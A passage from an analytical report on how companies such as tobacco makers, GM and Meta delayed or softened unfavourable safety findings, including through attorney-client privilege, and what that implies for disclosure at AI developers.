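The economists credited whoever started the process of discovery, so they credited the discovery of Enron's fraud to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called its whistleblower. They probably undercounted employees, because a reporter's scoop may begin with an employee's tip that nobody admits to.

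Money made a large difference to whether employees exposed fraud. An American who exposes fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. Of the employees who exposed fraud and gave their names, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

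Short sellers and analysts exposed 43 of the 152 cases, but they have little reason to study a developer whose shares are not publicly traded. Exposure at such a company depends more on employees, journalists and regulators.

### How long the known secrets lasted

The disclosure lag in the famous cases depends on which finding starts the clock.

| Finding | Company learned | Public learned | Lag in years |
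|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos: tumours in the Saranac mice | 1943 | Late 1970s or after | More than 30 |
| Tobacco: Brown & Williamson memo calling nicotine addictive | 1963 | 1994 | 31 |
| Tobacco: Philip Morris's experiments on rats | 1982 | 1994 | About 12 |
| Exxon: warming forecast shown to senior managers | 1977 | 2015 | 38 |
| Exxon: its scientists' forecasts in general | 1977 | 1985 | 8 |
| General Motors: weak ignition switch | 2001 | 2014 | 13 |
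| General Motors: switch linked to airbag failures | 2012 | 2014 | About 2 |

The 38 years for Exxon is how old a memo was when journalists published it, but the company's scientists were publishing similar forecasts in journals eight years after the memo. For most of the 13 years listed for General Motors, its engineers did not understand what they had found. The asbestos and tobacco rows, and the last General Motors row, show how long a company hid a finding it understood.

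The table has the same selection problem as the cases. Cover-ups exposed within six months rarely become famous, which makes the lags look long, while cover-ups that are still secret cannot appear in the table at all, which makes the lags look short. Ordinary frauds come out much faster. In the 2009 study, the median fraud exposed by outsiders had lasted 1.2 years, but that figure also leaves out frauds that nobody caught.

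### What silence from a young industry is worth

AI developers such as OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021, are too young for anyone to have exposed a thirty-year secret at one. The question is how much reassurance a few quiet years should give.

Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer hid a serious finding three years ago, and nothing has come out since. If q is the probability that a hidden finding would have surfaced by now, Bayes' rule lowers the observer's estimate to (1 − q)/(2 − q).

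If secrets at AI developers come out at a steady rate, half of them within the 31 years that the nicotine memo stayed hidden, then q is about 6% and the estimate falls only to 48%. If half come out within 12 years, as long as the rat experiments stayed hidden, the estimate falls to 46%. If they come out as financial frauds do, a third surface, half of those within 1.2 years, so q is about 27% and the estimate is 42%. The estimate falls below 20% only if the observer believes that more than three in four buried findings surface within three years.

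Some people who expect secrecy to fail do believe something like that. They may be right about AI developers, but they need evidence from AI developers to show it, and years without a known case of suppression are not enough. OpenAI's lags of 38 and 114 days in September 2026 don't show it either, because they describe findings the company chose to publish.

### A starting estimate

The two sets of figures measure different things. The drug studies count findings, while the fraud study counts companies in a given year.

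For soft suppression, the drug trials are the better guide. Among unfavourable trials, 92% of those for older drugs and 53% of those for newer ones failed to reach doctors in plain form. The older drugs are the closer match because AI developers have no register of planned safety tests like the FDA's. But journals were probably responsible for some of the missing trials, and AI developers can post bad results on their own websites. A reasonable starting estimate is that an unfavourable finding at an AI developer has about a 60% chance of reaching outsiders late, softened or not at all, though anything from 40% to 90% would be consistent with the evidence.

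An estimate of how often AI developers conceal safety findings can start from the 10% of large companies that commit securities fraud in an average year. Most of those companies misstated their accounts rather than hiding a danger, so the true rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because the 10% averages over many companies with nothing to hide, while AI developers test for dangerous behaviour and regularly find it. Nobody has measured either effect, so a reasonable estimate is still 10% per developer per year, with a range of perhaps 3% to 30%.

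If each of five leading developers has a 10% chance of concealing something serious in a given year, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them is doing so. That falls to 14% if each developer's chance is 3%, and rises to 83% if it is 30%. These figures assume the five are independent, which they are not. They compete for the same customers and investors, so pressure on one to conceal findings probably affects the others too. If so, years in which nobody conceals anything would be more common than these figures imply, as would years in which several developers do.

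## Meta's research on young users

Meta is a much closer precedent for OpenAI and Anthropic than drug makers or Arthur Andersen's audit clients. It trains frontier AI models and hires from the same pool of researchers in California, under the same employment laws. It has also employed social scientists for years to study how Facebook and Instagram affect their users. These researchers are well paid and could find other jobs fairly easily. If having such staff made suppression impossible, Meta should have been unable to suppress any findings.

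### The Instagram slides

From 2019, researchers at Instagram interviewed and surveyed teenagers about how the app made them feel. One slide from that year read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In a March 2020 slide, they reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Teenagers also blamed the app for anxiety and depression without being prompted.

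Executives were more positive in public. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a congressional committee that the research he had seen suggested connecting with people through social apps could be good for mental health. In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the company's research in August, the company sent them a six-page letter without the studies, and said it kept such work confidential so that staff could discuss it frankly.

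By then Frances Haugen, a product manager who had joined in 2019 to work on misinformation, had already copied the slides. Before she left in May 2021, she photographed tens of thousands of pages on the company's internal network. She gave them to Congress, the SEC and the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles about them in September. Haugen had no part in the Instagram studies but could read them because the company let most employees see one another's work.

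Facebook, which renamed itself Meta a few weeks later, replied that the *Journal* had misread the slides. It said the "one in three" figure applied only to girls who already had body image issues. It also said that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some of the research relied on only 40 teenagers, and none of it measured cause and effect.

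The first of these points matters. If 40% of girls had body image issues, for example, a third of them would be about 13% of all girls. The company was also right that teenagers' opinions about an app cannot prove what the app does to them. But even on the company's reading, the findings were worse than anything Zuckerberg or Mosseri had mentioned that spring. The spring statements look like selective emphasis, but the letter to the senators is closer to concealment, because the senators had asked for the research and the company chose not to send it.

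### Bullying per view and bullying per week

Arturo Béjar worked on safety as an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. While he was a contractor, staff surveyed more than 200,000 Instagram users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Of those aged 13 to 15, 13% reported receiving unwanted sexual advances, and more than a quarter had seen someone being bullied. In its public enforcement report for that summer, the company estimated that bullying and harassment made up five or six of every 10,000 views on Instagram.

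Both figures could be accurate. Suppose a teenager looks at 100 posts a day, and each has a 0.05% chance of containing bullying. Over a week, the chance of seeing at least one such post is 1 − 0.9995^700, or about 30%. Meta answered that the two figures measure different things and that it acts on both. Teenagers may also call something bullying that Meta's rules allow. But a parent deciding whether to let a child have an account needs the weekly figure, and Meta published the per-view figure. The makers of Ledger did much the same when they advertised 97% accuracy.

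Béjar made the survey public in November 2023. At the states' trial against Meta in August 2026, he testified that internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company admitted, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The states also questioned Mosseri about his public promotion of "Take a Break", a feature that reminds users to stop scrolling. According to National Law Review, an internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. Mosseri defended the company's record on child safety.

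### Project Mercury

Facebook had already run an experiment intended to measure cause and effect when it told the public in 2021 that its Instagram research did not do so. The experiment became widely known only in November 2025, when Reuters reported on a court filing by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies.

According to the school districts' lawyers, Meta worked on the study, called Project Mercury, in 2020 with the survey company Nielsen. Project staff asked people to stop using Facebook for a week, and those who did reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. This is much better evidence than the Instagram slides, because it doesn't depend on users' theories about what the app does to them. However, the result as quoted is about Facebook users generally, not teenagers in particular.

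The lawyers allege that Meta then cancelled further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. A researcher told Nick Clegg, then head of global public policy, that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. The lawyers also allege that Meta later told Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

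Meta replied that it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, argued that the study had found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better when they gave it up. This concern is reasonable, since participants know they have left Facebook for a week and may report feeling better because they expect to. A better design could reduce the problem by comparing people who expect a benefit with people who don't, or by measuring something other than mood.

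Researchers outside Meta faced the same difficulty and published anyway. In 2020 the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues published an experiment in which they paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small but detectable improvement. Anyone who read that paper knew roughly what Project Mercury had found, so the public lost less from the study's cancellation than from the withholding of the Saranac mouse results. Meta's result would still have been valuable, because legislators were asking the company what it knew and it could have run the experiment on far more people than any university could afford to pay.

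The school districts say Meta withheld a result and then declined to run the study that could have settled its doubts about it, while Meta says it dropped a poor study, as companies often do. The internal messages favor the school districts' account, because at least one researcher believed the causal result and told a senior executive so. But lawyers for one side chose the quotations, and no court has ruled on what they mean.

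### Research after the leak

In October 2021, the month Haugen testified to the Senate, the *New York Times* reported that the company was making some internal discussion groups about safety private, so that fewer employees could read them. The company said leaks hurt the teams working on these problems. Zuckerberg wrote to staff that attacking companies for studying their effects on the world would teach them that it was "safer not to look at all". He was defending Meta's research programme, but the incentive he described applied to Meta as well.

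In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on documents that current and former Meta employees had given Congress. According to the documents, Meta introduced new rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege might protect their communications. They could also describe findings more vaguely and avoid terms such as "illegal" or "not compliant". General Motors had similarly discouraged the use of the word "defect". In 2025 a judge in the District of Columbia refused to treat some of the lawyers' advice on Meta's research into teenagers as privileged.

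Two former researchers from Meta's virtual reality division, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. In April 2023 Sattizahn and a colleague had interviewed a family in Germany. The mother said she did not let her sons deal with strangers in virtual reality. Her teenage son interrupted to say that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten. Sattizahn said their manager told them to delete the recording and the notes of what the boy had said. According to the *Post*, the report that followed mentioned German parents' and teenagers' fears that strangers might groom children, but left out the boy's claim that it had already happened.

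Meta said that privacy rules require companies to delete information about children under 13 if they collect it without a parent's verified consent. That could justify deleting a recording about an identifiable child, but it doesn't explain why the report couldn't mention, without names, that one family had described such an approach. If a report mentions only parents' fears, readers will assume that the researchers found no actual cases.

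Savage testified that Meta knew many children under 13 used its virtual reality products and avoided collecting evidence of it. The U.S. Children's Online Privacy Protection Act gives companies a reason to avoid such evidence. It restricts the collection of data from children under 13, but it applies to a general service like Meta's only if the company actually knows that a particular user is that young. A researcher who records a child's age may therefore create a new legal duty for the company.

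Meta called the allegations nonsense and said they were based on selected documents. It said it had never banned research with young people and had approved nearly 180 studies related to the division since the start of 2022, on subjects including youth safety and well-being. That many approvals make a complete halt very unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against softening of the research, since Meta did not say how many proposals it had refused or what its lawyers had removed from the approved ones.

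### The states' lawsuit and the settlement

Haugen's documents also helped bring other internal documents to light. The states began investigating social media companies in 2021, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. In October 2023 dozens of them sued Meta, alleging that it had designed its apps to addict children and misled the public about the harm. According to DoingItLocal's *ATTORNEY GENERAL TONG, BIPARTISAN COALITION OF ATTORNEYS GENERAL SUE META* (2023), their complaint relied partly on material that former employees had released, but much of it rested on confidential files. The states could demand internal files that no employee had leaked.

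The federal trial began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Just before it started, Meta asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to bar a whistleblower from testifying, as a penalty for the states' alleged loss or destruction of evidence. She refused and called the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial*.

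On 26 August the states announced a settlement with Meta of up to $17 billion over ten years, subject to court approval (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The judge approved it the same day, after raising concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege (Atkins, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, 2026).

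Meta may pay much less than the headline figure. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* puts the expected payment at about $12.2 billion, rising to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, including comparable obligations for other platforms. Meta says about $5.3 billion depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar safety features and paying the same amount between them, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

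Spread over ten years, $12.2 billion is $1.22 billion a year, or about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Only part of it can be attributed to suppressing research, because the states also sued over the design of the apps and the collection of children's data, and the deal covers old claims about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. Meta also bears legal fees, years of bad publicity and limits on its product. By default, it must restrict users under 18 to two hours a day and lock them out between midnight and 6am unless a parent agrees otherwise.

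The settlement did not resolve the question of concealment. Meta denied the allegations and admitted nothing, and the trial ended before its fifth day. In a separate case, New Mexico won a $375 million jury verdict against Meta and a further award of $567 million to remedy the harm, Hunton reports. Florida refused to join the settlement and said it would go to trial. Claims by individuals and school districts also remain open. Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first school district's federal case in May 2026, and the next, by a district in Tucson, Arizona, is due for trial in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group.

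### Years instead of decades

Meta's disclosure lags are far shorter than those of the asbestos and tobacco companies.

| Finding | Meta had it | Public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram slides on body image | 2019–2020 | September 2021 | An employee from another team copied them |
| Survey of bad experiences | 2021 | November 2023 | A former contractor described it |
| Interview in Germany | April 2023 | September 2025 | Researchers went to Congress |
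| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | Lawyers quoted it in a court filing |

Three of the four came out within about two and a half years because insiders talked. This is good evidence that secrets don't last as long when employees move between jobs. The insiders were not all disgruntled or junior, and Béjar had been a director. Haugen's case also shows that secrecy depends as much on how many people can read a finding as on how many worked on it.

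Project Mercury, by contrast, stayed secret for about five years, although several employees knew the result, one of them compared the company's silence to the tobacco industry's, and the subject was in the news throughout. Haugen and Béjar came from the same labour market, but as far as is publicly known, nobody took this study to a newspaper. The public learned of it from lawyers, and without the lawsuits it might still be secret.

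Even a two-year delay may be too long for AI. Parents who learned of the slides in 2021 could act on them because Instagram was still in use. AI developers often replace a model within a year, and a warning about a withdrawn model helps mainly by showing what to look for in the next one.

The leak's effect on Meta's later research is harder to judge. The timing of the new rules suggests that Haugen's disclosures prompted them. But Meta had stopped Project Mercury before she copied anything, and lawsuits from most American states would probably have made the company more careful with its research anyway. The leak seems to have strengthened an existing habit. It also led Meta to close the open internal network that had made the leak possible, so a product manager in Haugen's position today would probably find fewer documents to copy.

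Most of the settlement's terms change the apps, but two could affect what Meta tells outsiders. A court order now forbids false or misleading statements about Meta's safety features, and the states can enforce it without proving a new breach of consumer law, as National Law Review points out. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company's information and may take concerns to the attorneys general. However, the auditor's job is to check the promised safety measures. None of the terms the states announced requires Meta to publish its research on how its apps affect teenagers, and the company could comply with the order on misleading statements by saying less.

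## Legal privilege and lawyer-run risk research

Meta's researchers benefited from involving lawyers because American courts recognize attorney-client privilege. A company sued by its customers or investigated by a regulator usually has to hand over relevant emails, reports and test results, but the privilege lets it withhold confidential communications made to get legal advice.

Privilege matters only when someone has the legal power to demand documents, and it never stops a company from publishing its own research. But lawsuits brought out many of the asbestos and tobacco papers and the result of Project Mercury. Because privilege limits what lawsuits can reach, it may add years to the delay before findings become public.

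### What privilege covers

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia sets out the conditions for privilege in *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, a 2025 ruling against Meta. Someone must have asked a professional lawyer, acting as a lawyer, for legal advice. The communication must relate to that request, and the people involved must have kept it confidential. The party claiming privilege must prove each condition.

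In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege can cover what ordinary employees, as well as executives, tell a company's lawyers. It also held that privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. An engineer can refuse to reveal what she told the lawyer about a fault, but she has to answer if asked under oath whether the fault exists.

Sending a document to a lawyer after writing it does not make it privileged. Bradley Heppner, a criminal defendant in New York, used Anthropic's Claude to produce about 30 documents on his defence and then shared them with his lawyers. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that they were not privileged, partly because Claude is not a lawyer and its users have no promise of confidentiality, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Some AI Chats Are Not Protected By Legal Privilege*.

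Work-product protection is separate from attorney-client privilege and applies to documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. It can cover test results and notes that contain no request for legal advice, but it is easier to overcome than the privilege. An opponent who badly needs the facts in such a document, and cannot get them elsewhere without great difficulty, may persuade a judge to order its release. Judges are much less likely to order the release of the lawyers' own opinions.

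Ledger is a hypothetical bookkeeping program that makes up entries when receipts are missing. In one case, an engineer's manager approves her test of the program on 2,000 sets of books, and she finds made-up entries in 60 of them. Customers sue a year later. In another case, a customer threatens to sue before anyone has tested the program. The company's top lawyer orders the same test to prepare a defence and tells the engineer to report only to him.

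| Material | If engineers ordered the test | If lawyers ordered it for the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that Ledger makes up entries | Staff must answer questions about it | Staff must answer questions about it |
| The test log and results | Company must hand them over | Company can probably withhold them, unless customers badly need them |
| The engineer's written report | Company must hand it over | Company can probably withhold it |
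| Her email asking a lawyer whether to warn customers | Company can withhold it | Company can withhold it |

Customers could run their own test on Ledger, so a judge would probably not think they needed the company's results. They would have a stronger claim to test results for a model that only its developer's staff could use.

Courts usually make a company list the documents it withholds, so customers who sue would at least learn that a report exists. Outsiders who haven't sued get no list and may not suspect there is a report.

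Tests often have both a business and a legal purpose, and American courts disagree about when privilege covers them. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington held that privilege applies if legal advice was one of the significant purposes of an internal investigation. In 2021 the appeals court that covers California held that judges should generally look for the primary purpose, which is a harder standard to meet. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the California case, then dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding the question.

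### Tobacco's lawyers and the crime-fraud exception

The Council for Tobacco Research, the cigarette makers' joint research body, gave most of its grants on the advice of scientists, but the companies' lawyers picked a separate set of studies called "special projects". Judge Gladys Kessler found in 2006 that the lawyers used these to produce evidence and friendly expert witnesses for court.

Privilege does not protect advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime or fraud. To use this crime-fraud exception, an opponent must give the judge some reason to suspect one, and the judge may then read the documents in private. Giving that reason is difficult when the best evidence is in the documents the opponent is asking to see.

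In 1992, in *Haines v. Liggett Group*, a lawsuit over a smoker's death, Judge Lee Sarokin applied the exception to papers about the special projects. He quoted meeting notes in which a lawyer explained that the companies had classed one scientist's work as a lawyers' project because "we wanted to protect it under the lawyers". An appeals court cancelled his order on procedural grounds and removed him from the case, so the papers stayed secret for several more years.

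Lawyers also gave advice about existing documents. In January 1985 J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, wrote a memo about clearing out the company's research files. He had marked some biological studies as "deadwood", and suggested that staff box them up and consider shipping them to the company's British parent. He had also advised that nobody in the research department should make notes or lists of what they removed. The memo does not prove that staff followed his advice. It became public among the papers that Merrell Williams copied.

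The largest release came after Minnesota sued the cigarette makers in 1994. The companies claimed privilege over so many documents that a court-appointed reviewer sorted them into categories and read samples from each. In March 1998 Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered the companies to hand over about 39,000 of the documents, largely because of the crime-fraud exception, and the Supreme Court declined to step in the following month. The companies complained that nobody had judged each document separately. They were partly right, since some honest legal advice was probably released with the rest. But getting the papers took a state government four years of litigation, which few injured customers could have paid for, and the order came 44 years after the "Frank Statement".

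### General Motors' legal staff

GM's lawyers did not direct the ignition switch research, but they handled the lawsuits over crashes in which airbags had failed to inflate, so they were among the few people at GM who could see many of the crashes together. In 2011 they asked engineers to investigate, but when the investigation stalled they did not take the matter to GM's general counsel, Michael Millikin. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2014 that he had learned of the defect in February 2014. His staff could settle a case for up to $5 million without asking him.

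Confidential settlements are not privileged communications, but they had a similar effect here. GM settled each crash for money, and the victims' families had no way to compare cases. Valukas also reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they thought the lawyers didn't want any. Courts have a harder time obtaining an unwritten finding than a privileged one, but an unwritten finding is also much less useful to engineers who later work on the problem.

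GM's later handling of the Valukas investigation is a more favorable example of privilege. The company published Valukas's report, but in January 2015 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that it could withhold his team's interview notes from the crash victims' lawyers. The victims already had the report and a vast number of GM's documents, and could question the same witnesses. Privilege therefore kept employees' frank conversations with Valukas's team private without keeping the facts secret.

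### Investigations of data breaches

Data breach investigations are a good guide to what AI developers might do after an accident, because a company that loses customers' data must quickly find out what went wrong and will almost certainly be sued. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 106 million people from the American bank Capital One. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to investigate breaches. After the theft, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same work but report to the lawyers.

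In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge, John Anderson, ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The bank had first paid for the work with money it labelled a business expense, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. Anderson concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. A district judge upheld his order the next month.

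*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) lists the factors that courts consider in such cases, including who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what the report contains, and who received it. The researchers interviewed more than 60 people to learn how these rules affect investigations. The interviewees included companies' own security staff, lawyers, forensic investigators and insurers (Baker, 2022, *The Cyberlaw Podcast*).

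Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements to the client's defences, and sometimes not to write a report at all. Lawyers also limited which of the client's employees could learn the conclusions, and kept written findings from insurers and regulators. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* quotes the researchers' conclusion that lawyers' zeal for confidentiality frequently harms the long-term security of their clients and of society.

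Interviews can show that these practices exist, but not exactly how often they occur, and forensic investigators may resent taking orders from lawyers. Still, the pattern fits the incentives created by the Capital One ruling. The bank lost protection partly because it had sent the report to people who could use it. Another company could respond by sharing its next report with fewer people or asking for the findings by phone. An investigation run this way combines several forms of soft suppression, even if the lawyers are all only trying to win a lawsuit.

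### Meta's lawyers

In October 2025 Williams ruled on four sets of messages between Meta researchers, dated from November 2022 to July 2023. The District of Columbia was suing Meta over harm to teenagers, and its lawyers had found the messages among documents Meta had given them. When the lawyers pointed out the messages, Meta claimed they were privileged and demanded them back. If Meta had withheld the messages from the start, outsiders might never have known what was in them.

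According to Williams, researchers in two of the sets passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. Another set concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the lawsuits. The last concerned a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had explicitly advised researchers to "remove", "block" and "limit" their work.

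The District argued that Meta had waived, or given up, its privilege. A client can waive privilege by revealing legal advice to outsiders, and a client who reveals part of the advice to gain an advantage in court may have to reveal the rest. In an October 2021 interview, Meta's head of global affairs had denied that the company commissioned research and then brushed it "under the carpet". Williams held that this did not waive privilege, because the executive had not disclosed any legal advice. An executive can therefore publicly deny that the company buries research while keeping its lawyers' advice about that research confidential.

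She ordered Meta to hand over the messages anyway, under the crime-fraud exception, which in the District also covers serious misconduct that is neither a crime nor a fraud. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability while it was already being sued. Probable cause is a fairly low standard, and she stressed that she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta replied that the discussions were "routine, appropriate" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

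*An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) explains that a federal court in California examined the same messages and reached the opposite result. The judge agreed that privilege does not protect a lawyer's advice to destroy evidence. But in two of the four documents, the researchers had discussed changes to a study that they did not make. In the others, they had redesigned the study or edited the slides, but the earlier versions still existed. The judge let Meta keep the lawyers' advice confidential and ordered it to produce those earlier versions. He warned that he might reconsider if they turned out not to exist.

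A state court in Los Angeles went further in January 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research, how to describe the findings, and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. Opponents may tell a jury that a company did not publish a study, but they cannot see the legal advice that may explain the decision.

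The Los Angeles rule protects advice on almost every form of soft suppression. A lawyer can recommend cancelling a study, choosing milder words or postponing publication, and the company can keep the recommendation secret. Its opponents can still get any study that exists, but they lose the best evidence of whether the company kept quiet deliberately. That evidence is often the only way to distinguish a cover-up from ordinary caution.

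Williams refused to change her decision in January 2026. In July the District's highest court declined to overturn her orders, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). The court would have intervened only if the record "clearly and indisputably" ruled out her conclusion, so its decision was not a full endorsement.

A month later, jurors in the states' trial saw similar messages about slides on teenagers' safety that Instagram staff had prepared for Mosseri in 2023, probably the same presentation as in the District's case. The slides reported that content on suicide, self-injury and eating disorders had an audience two and a half times bigger among teenagers than adults. According to Engadget's *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me' that Instagram employees limited his*, a company lawyer told staff to remove such figures to "limit"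 Mosseri's "exposure to this information". Mosseri testified that this was news to him and that he did not encourage his team to hide anything.

Francesco Fogu, the design director who worked on the slides, said he had never been told to hide data from leaders before. But the lawyers let him give the figures aloud, and the slides linked to reports that contained them. He also said the presentation led Instagram to create its special accounts for teenagers. The lawyer's advice probably had more effect on what the company could later prove Mosseri had read than on what he knew. It was similar to the request from Ledger's manager to have the number by phone, except that it came from a lawyer.

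George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's well-being team, testified that a colleague had told him the team existed primarily to protect the company in coming lawsuits, according to AP's *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states*. This is one former employee's recollection.

Courts have since become more suspicious of Meta's privilege claims. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered the company to review its claims over 300 documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had alleged a "culture of privilege abuse", citing Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", the usual abbreviation for attorney-client privilege (Atkins 2026, *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*). The hats may have been a joke, and the order to review the claims does not mean that they were false.

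### The defence of privilege

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups, filed a brief supporting Meta's appeal. Jenner & Block, the law firm that investigated GM, wrote it. The groups argue that companies ask lawyers how to obey complicated laws, and will stop asking if opponents can later read the questions. The Supreme Court made the same point in *Upjohn*, adding that an uncertain privilege is little better than none.

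The brief also defends lawyers who edit researchers' drafts. An employee may write "this is negligence" in her notes without knowing the word's legal meaning, and a jury may take it as the company's admission. A lawyer improves the document by asking her to state what she measured and to label her guesses. The business groups say that under Williams's reasoning, almost any advice that reduces legal risk could count as misconduct, because it makes the company's liability harder to prove.

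"Obscuring liability" is too vague a test, because a lawyer who advises a company to fix a dangerous product also makes the company harder to sue. Under the California approach, the test is whether the evidence survives, which is easier for lawyers to follow. But this approach doesn't help when lawyers persuade a company never to run a study, because then there is no earlier version for a judge to order the company to produce.

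The claim about candour is also plausible, and it fits Polinsky and Shavell's argument that firms test less when they cannot keep the results secret. A privileged investigation that leads to a repair is better for customers than no investigation. The main reason for doubt is the data-breach interviews, in which companies had the confidentiality they wanted, yet their lawyers often stopped investigators from writing down what had gone wrong or telling the staff who could fix it. Privilege may well lead companies to investigate more often while also giving them a reason to learn less from each investigation.

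### Whether AI developers use lawyers this way

Law firms already sell AI testing. DLA Piper, a large international firm, has promoted what it calls "legal red teaming", in which testers try to make a model break the law or create legal risk for its owner. Its customers are often companies that use AI rather than train it, but a frontier developer could buy the same kind of service.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive. Safety was one of the suspected issues in the dispute, and the company hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI announced the firm's conclusion that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. It published only a short summary of the findings, so outsiders could not check the conclusion. Companies normally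 keep the full findings of internal investigations private, so this is not evidence that WilmerHale found a hidden danger.

The best-known privilege disputes over frontier models have been about copyright. Authors suing Meta over the books it used to train its models asked a court to apply the crime-fraud exception to privilege. In February 2025 a judge agreed to read the disputed documents in private, because the exception might apply to Meta's alleged distribution of pirated material (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). In September another judge in the case held that the authors had not shown that the exception covered one document, which Meta created after the alleged crime was over.

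No publicly documented case involves a developer claiming privilege over safety findings about an AI model. The closest is Meta's Instagram research, since Meta may well use the same lawyers and habits for its AI models. The absence of a case is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because privilege disputes normally arise only when someone sues, asks for the right documents and is refused, and lawsuits over harm from AI models are still fairly new.

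Routine safety tests are unlikely to qualify for privilege. Developers run them to decide whether to release a model, publish many of the results in system cards, and would need them even if nobody sued. A judge who followed the Capital One ruling would probably order a developer to hand over the results, even if a lawyer's name appeared on the instructions. Involving lawyers would also slow the engineers down.

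Reviews of serious accidents are much better candidates for privilege. If an AI agent damages another company's systems, the developer will expect a lawsuit within days, and its lawyers will probably take charge of finding out what happened. They may also advise on whether to publish an embarrassing paper and how to word it, and under the Los Angeles rule that advice would stay secret. If the developer follows the practice in data breaches, its investigation could end without written conclusions, which would make it hard to distinguish from one that found nothing.

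Reporting laws limit how far developers can use legal privilege to keep safety findings secret. A developer cannot normally leave a fact out of the risk summaries it owes California under SB 53 just because a lawyer gathered it, but a lawyer can still help write the summaries.

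## Whether AI developers publish their bad results

AI developers publish a great deal about the faults of their own models, although lawyers can help a company keep documents private. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 runs to 186 pages, and the asbestos industry published nothing comparable.

People who think a habit of publishing bad results protects the public argue that researchers who expect to publish will object when a manager stops them, and that a company that reports most of its bad results will find it awkward to leave one out. But Exxon's scientists published too, while the company told newspaper readers something else. So it matters which results AI developers publish, and how much the wording changes before outsiders read it.

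### From experiment to publication

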